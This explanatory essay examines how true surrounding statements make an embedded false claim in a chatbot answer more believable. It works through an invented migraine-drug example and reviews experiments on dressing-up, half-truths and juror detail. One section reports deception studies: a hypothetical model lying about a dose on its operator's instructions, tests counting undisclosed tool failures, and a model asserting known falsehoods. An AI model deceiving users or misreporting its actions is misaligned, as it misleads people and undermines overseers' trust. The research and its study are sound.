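# How accurate surrounding detail makes a model's false claims more believable and more harmful

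## Errors in answers that are mostly true

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer a factual question with several paragraphs containing a dozen or more separate statements, most of them true. When one statement is false, it appears among accurate ones in the same fluent, even tone, and the reader often cannot tell which one is wrong. Experiments, most of them on text that people wrote, suggest that true statements can make a false one nearby more believable. If this also holds for chatbots, the danger of an error depends partly on the statements around it, which a simple count of errors does not measure.

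### A wrong dose among nineteen true statements

The medicine in the following example does not exist, and the answer is invented too. Suppose a woman who takes beldoprin for migraine asks a chatbot how much of it she can take in a day, and gets this reply (the numbers are only for reference):

> (1) Beldoprin is a painkiller. (2) It treats migraine. (3) It comes as a tablet. (4) Each tablet contains 10 mg. (5) The tablets are white. (6) The usual dose is one tablet. (7) Relief normally begins within an hour. (8) Food does not change how well it works. (9) The kidneys clear it from the body. (10) People with kidney disease need a lower dose. (11) The maximum dose for adults is 80 mg in 24 hours. (12) The most common side effect is nausea. (13) Some people become drowsy. (14) Alcohol makes the drowsiness worse. (15) Children under 12 should not take it. (16) Pharmacies supply it only on prescription.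 (17) Regulators first approved it in 2009. (18) A generic version went on sale in 2021. (19) The tablets keep for three years. (20) They should be stored below 25 °C.

Nineteen of these statements are true. Number 11 is false: the real maximum is 40 mg, half of what the answer gives.

Statement 11 is the *central claim*, the one that answers the reader's question or that the reader will act on. The other nineteen are the *surrounding detail*. Statement 11 is also an *embedded error*, because it is false and the rest of the answer is mostly true. An embedded error need not be the central claim. If the chatbot had got the year of approval wrong instead, the answer would still contain an embedded error, but the patient would take a safe number of tablets.

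Each numbered sentence is an *atomic claim*, the smallest statement in an answer that somebody can check on its own. Real answers are not already divided this way, so researchers have to split them, often with the help of another language model. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), a comparison of two ways of supplying a model with documents, the model that split the answers had to put one specific assertion in each claim, leave no pronouns unresolved, and omit anything that merely framed or hedged. If the beldoprin answer ended with a warning that the dose might be wrong, the last rule would exclude that warning from the list of claims. Splitting is still useful because a single grade for a whole answer can be high just because the answer is broadly on topic, which can hide a local error, as *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) points out.

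*Factual precision* is the share of an answer's atomic claims that evidence supports. In the notation of *FactCorrector* (2026),

$$Pr(y) = \frac{S(y)}{|A_y|}$$

where $y$ is the answer, $A_y$ is the set of its atomic claims, and $S(y)$ is the number of those claims that some chosen body of knowledge, such as Wikipedia, supports. For the beldoprin answer this comes to 19/20, or 0.95. It would also be 0.95 for the answer with the wrong year of approval.

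A claim can be true even when no source can be found to support it. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects in encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims verified as true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share found to be false stayed under 2%. The rest could not be verified. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model was not asserting more falsehoods on obscure subjects, but the audit cannot show this because some of the unverifiable claims may be false.

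*Belief uplift* concerns readers. Show one group of people statement 11 by itself, show another group the whole answer, and ask everyone how likely it is that the maximum is 80 mg. Then

belief uplift = average belief in the claim with its surroundings − average belief in the claim alone.

If readers who saw only the claim gave it a 50% chance of being true and those who saw the whole answer gave it 70%, the uplift would be 20 points (these figures, like the medicine, are invented). The uplift could also be negative if something in the surrounding text made readers suspicious. In *Gaming epistemic vigilance*, a doctoral thesis in cognitive science, Szegőfi (2025) calls the uplift the "dressing-up effect" when it appears because one source states a doubtful claim together with claims the audience already accepts.

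*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its statements are true. About 95% of the claims that a well-calibrated model makes with 95% confidence are true. Suppose the model had attached 95% confidence to each of the twenty statements about beldoprin. Nineteen of them were true, so its calibration on this answer would be perfect, but the patient would see the same figure beside the wrong dose as beside the colour of the tablets.

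Real answers are often mostly true but partly wrong. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per response, that 4.5% of its claims were wrong, and that 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For the older GPT-4o, 12.9% of claims were wrong and 20.6% of responses contained at least one major error.

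Models have improved since then, but the share of answers containing an error can fall more slowly than the error rate per claim if answers also make more claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The newer model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because each made more claims. Later gains were larger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial ones.

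Aigazine reports that 0.8% of the claims made by GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025, were wrong. If errors occurred independently at that rate, an answer with twenty claims would have a probability of $1 - 0.992^{20}$, or about 15%, of containing at least one error. More than nine out of ten answers with an error would contain exactly one, along with nineteen true claims. Greater accuracy makes errors both rarer and more isolated, so total harm can fall while each remaining error becomes harder to spot.

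### Four properties that tend to travel together

How central a claim is depends on the question. If the patient had asked where to keep her tablets, statement 20 would be central and the dose would be a detail in the same answer. The level of detail depends on how much the text contains. Deleting the approval year, the generic version and the shelf life would make the answer less detailed, but the dose would be just as wrong.

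The accuracy of the detail can change while the amount stays the same. If the answer says the tablets are blue instead of white, it still makes twenty claims. A patient holding a white tablet will notice the mistake, but the answer will look just as good to someone who has never seen the packet. This is why Szegőfi requires only that the audience *perceive* the accompanying claims as accurate.

By Szegőfi's definition, the accompanying claims need not support the central claim. The colour of the tablets, for example, has no bearing on the dose. A sentence reporting that patients in a trial took 80 mg a day for a year without harm would, if true, be a reason to believe the figure.

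An experimenter who compares statement 11 alone with the full answer changes several of these at once. If belief rises, the cause might be the answer's length, the accuracy of the other statements, or readers' sense that mentioning kidneys and side effects justified the figure. Szegőfi added comparisons to separate these explanations. One surrounded the doubtful claim with implausible statements of matching length. Another kept the plausible statements but replaced the doubtful claim with its opposite, on the reasoning that the same statement cannot justify both a claim and its denial. So when a study reports that "detail" persuades people, it helps to check which property the researchers varied.

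Unlike the other factors, centrality depends on the reader's situation. Szegőfi's "target claim" is the statement that a communicator wants the audience to believe. A propagandist chooses that statement deliberately, whereas the wrong dose of beldoprin was an error that nobody chose.

### Wrong, misleading or dishonest

*Paltering* means misleading someone with true statements. Suppose the patient has kidney disease and asks whether beldoprin is safe for her, and the answer includes the statement that nobody in the trials suffered kidney damage. That is true, because the trials excluded people with kidney disease. Every atomic claim would pass a check and factual precision would be 1, but she would come away with a false belief. Gnomon Wise (2025) says that accurate information can mislead when its context is missing or distorted, and that malicious intent is hardest to discern in such cases.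 An embedded error is easier to deal with than paltering in one respect, because a checker can mark a sentence as false.

The *illusory truth effect* comes from repetition of the claim itself: people tend to believe a false statement more after hearing it several times. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, the brain processes a repeated statement more easily, and people often mistake that ease for truth. A patient who reads "80 mg" on three websites is exposed to this kind of repetition, but the beldoprin answer gives the dose only once. Chatbots sometimes end a long answer with a recap, and if the recap repeats the dose, an experimenter can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the surrounding detail. Repetition may also make the source of a statement seem more credible, as *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility*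 (2025) found in four preregistered experiments.

A false statement is not necessarily a lie. Suppose three models give the same beldoprin answer, word for word. The first gives 80 mg however the question is phrased, because the figure in its training text was wrong. The second has no settled figure and produces 40, 60 or 80 mg on different tries. The third gives 40 mg when asked plainly, but 80 mg when the company that runs the chatbot has instructed it to promote sales. The patient runs the same risk in each case, but only the third model is dishonest, because its answer contradicts what it otherwise represents as true.

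*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs match the facts. It argues that developers often mistake tests of truthfulness for tests of honesty, though those tests mostly measure accuracy. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK elicits a model's belief and then tests whether the model contradicts that belief when pressured to lie.

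Developers also separate factual errors from deception of users in their system cards, the documents in which they publish safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers them in different chapters. One of its deception tests gives the model a task that needs a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final message fails to disclose that the tool was unavailable. Accuracy and honesty can also change independently between versions of a model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. On factual questions it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

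The line between error and deception is not always clear. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took, and reports a rate of 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in real traffic. The behaviours it counts as deception include fabricating facts, which many people would call an error, and being more confident in the final answer than in the internal reasoning.

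Overconfident answers are a reason to measure what readers come to believe when testing a model's honesty. Suppose a model tells a patient twenty things about her tablets. It is sure of nineteen, including the colour, and unsure of the dose, but it states them all with equal confidence. It has said nothing it believes to be false, yet she will tend to trust the dose about as much as the colour because she isn't told that the model was unsure. A test that only compares each statement with the model's belief would pass this answer, and would also pass paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. It is reasonable to test honesty as a property of the speaker alone, provided somebody separately measures the effects on readers. OpenAI singles out deception partly because of its effect on people, since a model that misrepresents its work interferes with their ability to supervise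 it.

Researchers do not yet know whether readers respond to a model's errors as they do to a person's lies. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) treats hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models generate, as misinformation without intent to deceive. Its examples include Air Canada's chatbot, which misled a customer about bereavement fares. Fluency and an authoritative tone may make hallucinations credible, but Shao calls their persuasiveness speculative and says it needs empirical testing.

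The accurate detail may make the beldoprin patient more likely to believe the wrong dose. That belief harms her only if she acts on it, and she might ask a pharmacist first. Developers who report a factual precision of 0.95 could miss the harm, and a confidence figure beside the dose could make her more or less wary of it. If accurate detail around an error does not make the error more believable, it gives developers no reason to change the scores.

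## Experiments that place true statements beside a false one

Propagandists have long assumed that true statements help people believe a false one. Ion Pacepa, a former Romanian intelligence officer, wrote that a disinformation story needs a "kernel of truth" to make it credible, and Szegőfi quotes similar advice from other practitioners. Szegőfi also warns that people who run influence campaigns have reason to exaggerate how well their methods work. Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist at the KGB, said he had never seen a detailed analysis of whether such operations succeeded.

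*Dressing-up disinformation* (2026), a preprint by Szegőfi, Oana Stanciu and Christophe Heintz, reports experiments designed to measure belief uplift. Other researchers have varied the order of true and false statements, whether the surrounding text supports the error, or how many outlandish headlines people read beforehand. All of these experiments used short texts or headlines rather than chatbot answers, so applying their results to chatbots is an inference.

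### Doubtful claims in believable company

Szegőfi's team wrote twelve short scenarios about art, health, biology and history. They avoided politics because readers' loyalties would have made the results hard to interpret. Each scenario had a target claim, the opposite of that claim, some plausible accompanying claims and some implausible ones. The team asked 140 people to rate the statements one at a time, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 6 (completely accurate), and collected about 37 ratings for each. They kept only the six scenarios in which the target and the implausible claims averaged below 3 and the plausible claims averaged above 4.5.

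In the main experiment, about 300 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read scenarios built from these statements. Participants first read a whole scenario without any question. On the next page, they saw it again with the target claim underlined and rated the accuracy of only that claim. In a follow-up with 78 people, one speaker made the target claim and another made the accompanying claims.

| What participants read | Average rating of the target (1 to 6) |
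|---|---|
| Target alone | 2.69 |
| Plausible claims, then target | 3.33 |
| Target, then plausible claims | 3.34 |
| Implausible claims, then target | 2.57 |
| Plausible claims from another speaker, then target | 2.41 |
| Implausible claims from another speaker, then target | 2.39 |

Placing the target statement beside plausible ones raised its rating by 0.64 points. This is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, because individual ratings varied a lot (the standard deviation was about 1.5). In all six scenarios, the target's average rating beside plausible statements was at least as high as its rating alone.

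The other comparisons test explanations for the uplift. One possible explanation is that people treat a long message as a sign of expertise, whatever it contains. If so, implausible claims of the same length should also have raised the target's rating, but the target was rated 2.57 beside them, slightly lower than when it stood alone. The difference could easily be chance.

Order made no difference. The team calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and the data were nearly eight times more likely if order had no effect than if it had one. This counts against the idea that people trust a speaker by default until something makes them suspicious. If that were true, an implausible target should do worse when it comes first.

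When the team replaced each target with its opposite, the opposite also became more believable, by about 0.8 points. The plausible claims therefore weren't simply good reasons to believe the target, and the effect isn't specific to falsehoods. If it carries over to chatbots, the nineteen true statements about beldoprin would also make the correct maximum of 40 mg more believable, and they would do harm only when the dose given is wrong.

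When one person made the surrounding claims and another made the target claim, the surrounding claims no longer had a detectable effect on how much participants believed the target. Its average rating was 2.41 when the first person's claims were plausible and 2.39 when they were implausible. This experiment had no same-speaker group, so the team compared its ratings with those from the earlier experiment, which used separately recruited participants. The two speakers were also in conversation, and some participants may have assumed that they disagreed. Still, the same participants gave both the 2.41 and the 2.39, so differences between samples can't explain why those two figures are so close.

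The result fits the idea that when someone says several believable things, people see them as more reliable and so are more inclined to believe their next claim. The team also simulated readers who reason this way and found a dressing-up effect there too. The effect appeared when all the statements came from one source, as they normally do in a chatbot's answer.

### Bets on the doubtful claim

Participants had no money at stake when they rated statements, so some may have answered carelessly. The team therefore ran a third experiment with 296 people on Prolific, another recruitment site, and gave them 10 pence for each scenario. Participants could bet any part of the money on the target being true, and they won triple their stake if it was. They had 35 seconds per scenario, enough to read it but not to look up the answer.

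People bet on the target 64.5% of the time when they saw it alone and 70.1% of the time when they saw it with plausible claims. In a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between scenarios, the odds of betting rose by 37% (95% confidence interval: 8% to 75%).

Nearly two thirds of decisions were bets, even though earlier participants had rated the claims as mostly inaccurate. The payoff explains much of this. A correct bet returned three times the stake, so betting made sense for anyone who thought the claim had more than about a one-in-three chance of being true. People who bet on a claim therefore didn't necessarily believe it. Most people staked either nothing or the full 10 pence, so the team analysed only whether they bet.

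In the betting experiment, the effect persisted with money at stake, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation. The experiment can't establish whether money weakened the effect, because a change in betting can't be converted into a change on the six-point scale. It also had no group that read implausible claims of matching length, so only the ratings provide evidence against the length explanation.

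### How far these results can be trusted

The team preregistered all three experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. They later replaced the planned nonparametric tests with mixed-effects models, which can account for each person rating several scenarios. Szegőfi reports that the planned tests give results consistent with those of the models.

The experiments can show that the effect is unlikely to be an accident of which people took part. But they used only six scenarios, so they are much weaker evidence about whether it would appear with other topics and kinds of claim. Health was one of the subjects, but no participant was making a medical decision, such as how many tablets to take.

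The paper's total of 817 participants includes the 140 people who rated the statements beforehand. Szegőfi's account of the group that saw the target alone is not entirely consistent. The main text describes random assignment to all the conditions, while the supplement describes a separate group who rated single statements. If the team chose targets because they scored low, and then used those scores as the baseline, the baseline would be a little too low and the uplift a little too large. But a baseline that was too low can't explain why targets scored 0.76 points higher beside plausible claims than beside implausible ones, because the team measured both conditions in a new sample.

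Even beside plausible statements, the target's average rating was 3.33, below the scale's midpoint of 3.5. The typical participant went from thinking the target was probably inaccurate to being nearly undecided. That is a large change for some decisions. A patient who would have dismissed "80 mg" as a misprint may now think it worth trying. But the average participant did not come to believe the target, and the team expects plausible statements to do little for claims that the audience considers nearly impossible, such as a flat Earth.

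The two-speaker result makes it likely that increased trust in the speaker explains the effect, but the team did not ask participants how reliable they thought the speaker was. Szegőfi recommends that future studies add a rating of the speaker after each scenario, which would test this explanation directly.

The plausible claims also had to be ones that a typical participant would accept on reading. If a claim is too obvious, the audience learns nothing about the speaker from accepting it, and if it sounds wrong, it may backfire. But much of the beldoprin answer consists of details that few patients know, such as whether the kidneys clear the drug or when regulators approved it, so patients can't give the chatbot credit for getting them right in the way that Szegőfi's participants could.

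### True first or false first

Barchetti, Neybert, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, found that the order of true and false statements matters a great deal. They first asked 383 undergraduates to rate 61 statements about sustainability and genetically modified (GM) food. They kept statements that students correctly recognised as true or false and on which liberals and conservatives agreed. They then joined pairs of these statements with "therefore" to make short social media posts. One post began with the true statement that going green can cost businesses money and concluded falsely that sustainability therefore means putting the environment before people.

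In the sustainability experiment, each of 287 participants read one post and rated how truthful and how honest it was on seven-point scales, and the team averaged the two ratings. Another experiment, with 425 other people, used posts about GM food. The team also used a scale to measure each person's "bullshit receptivity", psychologists' term for the tendency to find profound meaning in empty sentences made of buzzwords, such as "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity".

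| Post | Sustainability, all readers | GM food, low receptivity | GM food, medium receptivity | GM food, high receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, therefore true | 5.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| True, therefore false | 5.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| False, therefore true | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| False, therefore false | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

In the sustainability experiment, posts that began with a true statement and ended with a false one scored 5.0. Posts with the false statement first scored 4.1, although the team used the same statements in both positions. Half-true posts scored about as high as wholly true ones when they opened with the true statement and about as low as wholly false ones when they opened with the false statement, so participants did not simply average the two halves.

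The experiments by Barchetti and colleagues show that a true opening makes a half-false message look more truthful. They conclude that people believe a false claim more when a true claim precedes it, but their data don't establish this, because participants rated the whole post and no group saw the false claim alone. A reader who judges a post mainly by its opening would give a high rating to a true claim followed by a false one, even if she believed the false claim no more than she would have by itself.

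The word "therefore" probably explains much of the disagreement with Szegőfi's team about order. It makes the first statement a reason and the second a conclusion, so swapping them changes the argument as well as the order. An argument that opens with a falsehood fails from the start, whereas one that opens with a truth goes wrong only when it reaches a false conclusion. In Szegőfi's study, the accompanying claims were not offered as reasons for the target claim, so moving them changed only their position.

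The timing of the question may also matter. Szegőfi's participants read the whole scenario, then saw it again with one sentence underlined before they gave a rating, so they could use a later statement to revise their view of an earlier one. Participants in the half-truth experiments gave a single verdict on a single post, so a bad first impression could affect the result more. An experimenter could test both explanations by replacing "therefore" with "also" in half of the posts and asking about each statement separately. Nobody appears to have done this, or to have independently repeated either team's experiments.

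Neither explanation gives much reason to think that moving the wrong dose to the end of the beldoprin answer would change how much a patient believes it. That answer is mostly a list of facts, so it is closer to Szegőfi's scenarios. Order might matter more when a chatbot reasons in steps, because later steps would then build on an early error.

### Careful readers and the half-truth effect

In the GM food experiment, order mattered only for people who were unimpressed by empty statements. They rated the half-true post 3.1 when it began with the truth and 2.2 when it began with the falsehood. People who were moderately or highly impressed by such statements gave all four kinds of post similar ratings. Barchetti and colleagues suggest that sceptical readers check the opening statement and then keep to that judgment, while receptive readers accept both true and false openings.

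Sceptical readers rated the post with a true opening and a false ending as less truthful than the most receptive readers did (3.1 against 3.8). Their greater sensitivity to how the post began therefore doesn't mean that careful readers are easier to fool. The size of the groups is also uncertain, because the published table for this experiment repeats the group sizes from the sustainability experiment, which add up to 287 people instead of 425. The result should be replicated before anyone bases advice on it.

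The team also tested corrections by showing participants each post again with a note in red that explained what was false or why the conclusion did not follow. Participants later rated the original post again. In the sustainability experiment, ratings fell for every kind of post. The true-then-false post dropped only from 5.0 to 4.6, still well above the 3.7 that the false-then-true post received. Even wholly true posts fell from 5.3 to 4.5, perhaps because their notes also pointed out the faulty "therefore".

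In the GM food experiment, sceptical and highly receptive readers rated every kind of post significantly lower after the correction, except the post with a true opening and a false ending. Ratings for that post did fall a little, so the exception may be due to chance. If it is real, a warning attached to a mostly true answer might be less effective than its author expects. A chatbot's developer would want to test whether a warning makes a patient less likely to believe a wrong dose without also making them doubt correct storage instructions in the same answer.

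### When the surroundings support the error

In the dressing-up experiments, the accompanying claims were not meant as evidence for the target claim. But chatbots often give reasons for what they assert, and those reasons may make an error more convincing than unrelated facts would. A conference abstract by van Moort and Rapp, *Supportively beneficial or convincingly problematic?*, describes an experiment on this with 82 Dutch speakers.

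Participants first rated whether ideas about well-known historical topics were true. The next day they read 32 short texts about those topics and rated the ideas again. Each text had an introduction, one or two sentences of context, a target statement and a closing sentence. The target was either true or false, and the context either supported it or called it into question. Every participant read one of the four versions of each text.

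False targets led to more wrong answers only when the context supported them. When the context cast doubt on a false target, participants' answers after reading were about as accurate as on the day before. People also gave more correct answers after reading a true target in a context that supported it. Presenting the text as a tweet or as plain prose made no difference, although van Moort and Rapp caution that the rating task may have made people read both formats with unusual care.

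In this experiment, the same people gave ratings before and after reading, which provides a baseline that the half-truth experiments lack. It also used history that many participants should have known, so the supporting sentences could mislead people about familiar subjects. But every context either supported the target statement or undermined it. Without neutral contexts, the experiment can't separate the effect of the support from the effect of reading a false statement that nothing contradicted.

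Van Moort and Rapp varied whether the context supported the target, not whether it was accurate, so their result concerns a different property from the one Szegőfi's team varied. Szegőfi's results suggest that believable statements around a false claim can be enough to make it more believable, even when they don't support it. Van Moort and Rapp's results suggest that a supportive story around an error can mislead readers even when they already have some relevant knowledge. No experiment described here tests both kinds of context on the same false claim, so which has the stronger effect is unknown.

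### Outlandish headlines and mostly true feeds

Unbelievable surroundings can also make a false claim more believable, according to five experiments by a team that included Reed Orchinik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Scientific American's *How Blatantly False Headlines Can Distort What We Believe In* describes the experiments, which had nearly 5,500 participants in the United States. Participants who saw a stream of headlines in which between 58% and 80% were implausible or false became more likely to believe milder falsehoods on unrelated subjects than people who had seen fewer outlandish headlines.

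The team varied the set-up across experiments. In one, people rated how believable 60 headlines were, drawn from a pool of 300 that the researchers had invented. In another, they judged real headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined. Two experiments asked people to just read a long list of headlines, as they might when scrolling through social media, and then judge a short one. The effect appeared among both liberals and conservatives.

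A likely explanation is contrast, in which a merely doubtful headline looks reasonable after a run of absurd ones. Da Silva's undergraduate thesis, *Misinformation Across Generations* (2025), describes this as a narrowing of what people count as implausible, and cites the original paper as Levari and colleagues (2024). Contrast need not conflict with the dressing-up effect, because contrast can affect how odd a claim looks beside others while dressing-up can affect how far people trust the person making it.

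In one condition of Szegőfi's experiments, the target followed implausible claims from the same speaker. It could have benefited from contrast with them, but it did not. The implausible claims may have damaged the speaker's credibility, cancelling any gain from contrast. There were also only a few of them, and the target was itself implausible enough to score below 3. The headline experiments used long streams of headlines, and the ones that benefited were less outlandish than those around them.

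In master's research reported in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation* (2024), Orchinik randomly assigned people to a news feed of mostly true or mostly false headlines. People who saw mostly true headlines were more likely to mistake a false one for true, and those who saw mostly false headlines were more likely to mistake a true one for false. They also made their mistakes on the rarer kind of headline more quickly, which suggests that they were relying on an expectation formed from the feed. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports the same pattern in a replication with financial incentives.

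False headlines were easier to accept among mostly true ones, as Szegőfi's team would expect from the dressing-up effect. But a news feed usually carries headlines from many outlets, and in Szegőfi's experiment true statements from one speaker did not make another speaker's claim more believable. Readers may treat the feed itself as a kind of source and learn how accurate it usually is, which they can't do from a brief exchange between two strangers. A chatbot user could learn in the same way over weeks of good answers. Some of the trust in a wrong dose would then come from earlier conversations and not from the other nineteen statements.

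The results from Orchinik's feeds and from the outlandish headlines seem to suggest opposite effects for a stream of falsehoods. The difference may depend on whether the false headlines are absurd or merely wrong. Absurd headlines change what readers find plausible, while ordinary false ones mainly show readers that the feed is unreliable, though many real falsehoods do both.

Da Silva tried to reproduce the effect of outlandish headlines with 189 participants but did not find it. People read 15 headlines, either nine or one of which were implausible, and then rated three false headlines of middling plausibility, including one about pink dolphins. On a five-point scale, average belief was 2.64 after many implausible headlines and 2.60 after few (p = .69). The data are compatible with a true difference between about −0.2 and +0.3 points, so the study could have missed a small effect. Participants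 also read only 15 headlines, compared with 60 in one of the original experiments.

The group that saw many implausible headlines also saw fewer true ones, three out of fifteen compared with eleven out of fifteen for the other group. Contrast with the implausible headlines should have made the first group more accepting of the dolphin headline, but learning that most headlines were false should have made them less accepting. If both effects occurred, they could have cancelled out. To separate them, an experimenter would need to hold the share of true headlines constant while changing how absurd the false ones are.

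Szegőfi, Heintz and Sacha Altay found that contradictory claims do a different kind of harm. In two preregistered experiments with 2,607 participants, they added claims that conflicted with reliable information about sunscreen or GM food, and often with one another. Readers became less certain of the reliable information and felt more overloaded, even when they had started with favourable views of the subject. Most chatbot answers are neither absurd nor full of contradictions, so the beldoprin patient's situation is closer to the mostly true feeds than to either of these large sets of false claims.

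## Whether detail persuades even when nobody can check it

Readers in the dressing-up experiments could recognise the surrounding statements as believable, but the beldoprin patient cannot judge most of the details in the answer she received. Those details might still persuade her just by being specific. Psychologists have studied this in simulated trials, where a witness mentions small details that the jurors cannot check.

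### Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi

These studies use mock jurors, usually students, who read or watch a trial and then give a verdict. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) gave them two cases in which eyewitnesses contradicted each other. In a civil case about a car that hit a pedestrian, the relative amount of detail on each side affected how credible jurors found the witnesses and how they divided the blame. In a robbery and murder case, the amount of detail the prosecution's witness gave affected judgments of guilt.

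The following year Bell and Loftus published two more experiments, with 424 students in all, which Cutler and Penrod (1995) describe in *Mistaken identification*. In the first, 302 students read a summary of a trial. In one version the prosecution's witness had seen a boy buy "a few store items", and in another she had seen him buy a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. When she gave this kind of detail, 33% of the students convicted, compared with 21% when she was vague. Detail from the defence's witness lowered convictions from 31% to 23%, though that difference was only marginally significant.

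In such a trial, the central claim is that the defendant is the culprit, and the shopping is surrounding detail. Jurors had no way of finding out what the boy bought, so the accuracy of that detail wasn't why they found the witness more believable. Length probably doesn't explain the effect either, because the versions differed by only a few words, and in the dressing-up study, implausible padding as long as the plausible claims didn't increase belief.

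Bell and Loftus also varied whether the shopper was the culprit or a bystander. According to Iida, Itsukushima and Mah, in *Detailed information mitigates confidence inflation* (2020), this did not significantly affect verdicts, but it did affect jurors' estimates of how likely the defendant was to be guilty.

In the second experiment, with 122 students, the prosecution's witness was always vague. The defence's witness, who said the defendant was not the culprit, was either vague or detailed. In half of the versions, a lawyer also asked the prosecution's witness about the items, and she replied that she couldn't remember them.

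| Share of jurors who convicted | Defence witness vague | Defence witness detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items | 25% | 31% |
| The prosecution witness could not remember the items | 47% | 6% |

The defence witness's mention of Milk Duds and Diet Pepsi cut convictions from 47% to 6% when the prosecution's witness admitted that she couldn't remember the items. The detail had no significant effect when nobody asked her about them.

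That gap of 41 points probably overstates the effect. The prosecution witness's lapse lowered convictions by 25 points when the opposing witness was detailed, which makes sense. But it raised them by 22 points when the opposing witness was vague, and it is hard to see why forgetting something would make her more convincing. Each group had only about thirty jurors, so chance may account for part of the difference.

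Bell suggests in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* that jurors used the details to judge the witness's memory. A witness who remembers the brand of a drink seems to have been paying attention, so she probably remembers the culprit's face too. The ratings from the first 1989 experiment fit this account, since jurors who read more detailed testimony thought the witness had a better memory for the face and had paid more attention to the culprit. In the 1988 study, some jurors gave this kind of reason for their verdicts. But jurors may have settled on a verdict first and then adjusted their opinion of the witness to fit it, so the ratings don't prove that beliefs about memory produced the verdicts.

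### Remembering the room and forgetting the face

The jurors' inference would be sound if people who remember trivial details also tend to remember faces. Gary Wells and Michael Leippe tested this in 1981 by staging a theft in front of 107 students. The students answered 11 questions about peripheral details of the scene and then tried to pick the thief from a set of photographs. Those who identified the thief correctly remembered the peripheral details slightly less well than those who picked an innocent person.

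This may be because attention is limited, so a witness who studies the thief's face notices less of the rest of the room. Research on weapons is consistent with this. In an experiment by Cutler, Penrod and a colleague, 46% of people made a correct judgment at a line-up when the robber had kept his gun hidden, compared with 26% when he had waved it about.

How much a detail should change a juror's mind depends on how often accurate and mistaken witnesses supply it. If $C$ means that the identification is correct and $D$ means that the witness recalls the small details, then

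$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(\text{not } C \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

Suppose half of all witnesses pick the right person, and 60% of both the accurate and the mistaken ones recall the details. Even if the details are all true, they then give a juror no further reason to believe the identification, which still has a 50% chance of being correct. If only 50% of accurate witnesses recall them, compared with 60% of mistaken ones, hearing the details should lower the juror's estimate to about 45%. These percentages are invented, but Wells and Leippe found a difference in the same direction as the second case.

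A speaker can also get accurate details from someone else. According to Palo Alto University's *The impact of variations in confession evidence on jurors’ decision-making*, a quarter of people later exonerated by DNA evidence had falsely confessed. Many false confessions contain accurate details that the police had not made public, and the suspects probably picked them up during the interrogation. Jurors find a confession more credible when it matches the facts of the crime, but a match that comes from the interrogation shows only that the interrogators knew those facts.

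### When a small detail turns out to be wrong

Wells and Leippe also tested what happens when somebody does check. They filmed 48 of their witnesses under cross-examination and showed the recordings to 96 mock jurors. With half of the witnesses, the lawyer cited police records to point out each peripheral detail the witness got wrong.

| Share of jurors who believed the identification | Accurate witnesses | Mistaken witnesses |
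|---|---|---|
| Lawyer left the errors alone | 75% | 71% |
| Lawyer exposed the errors | 38% | 58% |

When the lawyer did not point out the errors, jurors could barely tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, and the number of details a witness got wrong had almost no relation to whether jurors believed her (a correlation of −0.03). When the lawyer exposed the errors, jurors believed both kinds of witness less, but their belief in the accurate ones fell far more. If half of the witnesses were accurate, jurors would have judged 52% of all witnesses correctly when the errors were not pointed out and 40% when they were.

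Witnesses also lose credibility when they contradict themselves about small things. Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995), in *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness*, showed 100 students a film of a bank teller giving evidence about a robbery. In some versions she had changed her story about central details, such as whether the robber was clean-shaven, and in others about peripheral ones, such as the model of his car. On a scale from 0 to 6, the students rated her credibility at 3.12 when she was consistent, 1.96 after central contradictions and 1.88 after peripheral ones.

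The effect on verdicts was less clear. Convictions fell from 32% to 12% with central contradictions alone and to 20% with peripheral ones alone, but only the central contradictions had a statistically significant effect. Each group had 25 people, so the fall from 32% to 20% amounts to three jurors, and the experiment can't rule out an effect of peripheral contradictions. Jurors also doubted this witness even when she was consistent. An earlier experiment by Rod Lindsay and colleagues found no effect on verdicts when a witness contradicted herself about the culprit's hair colour.

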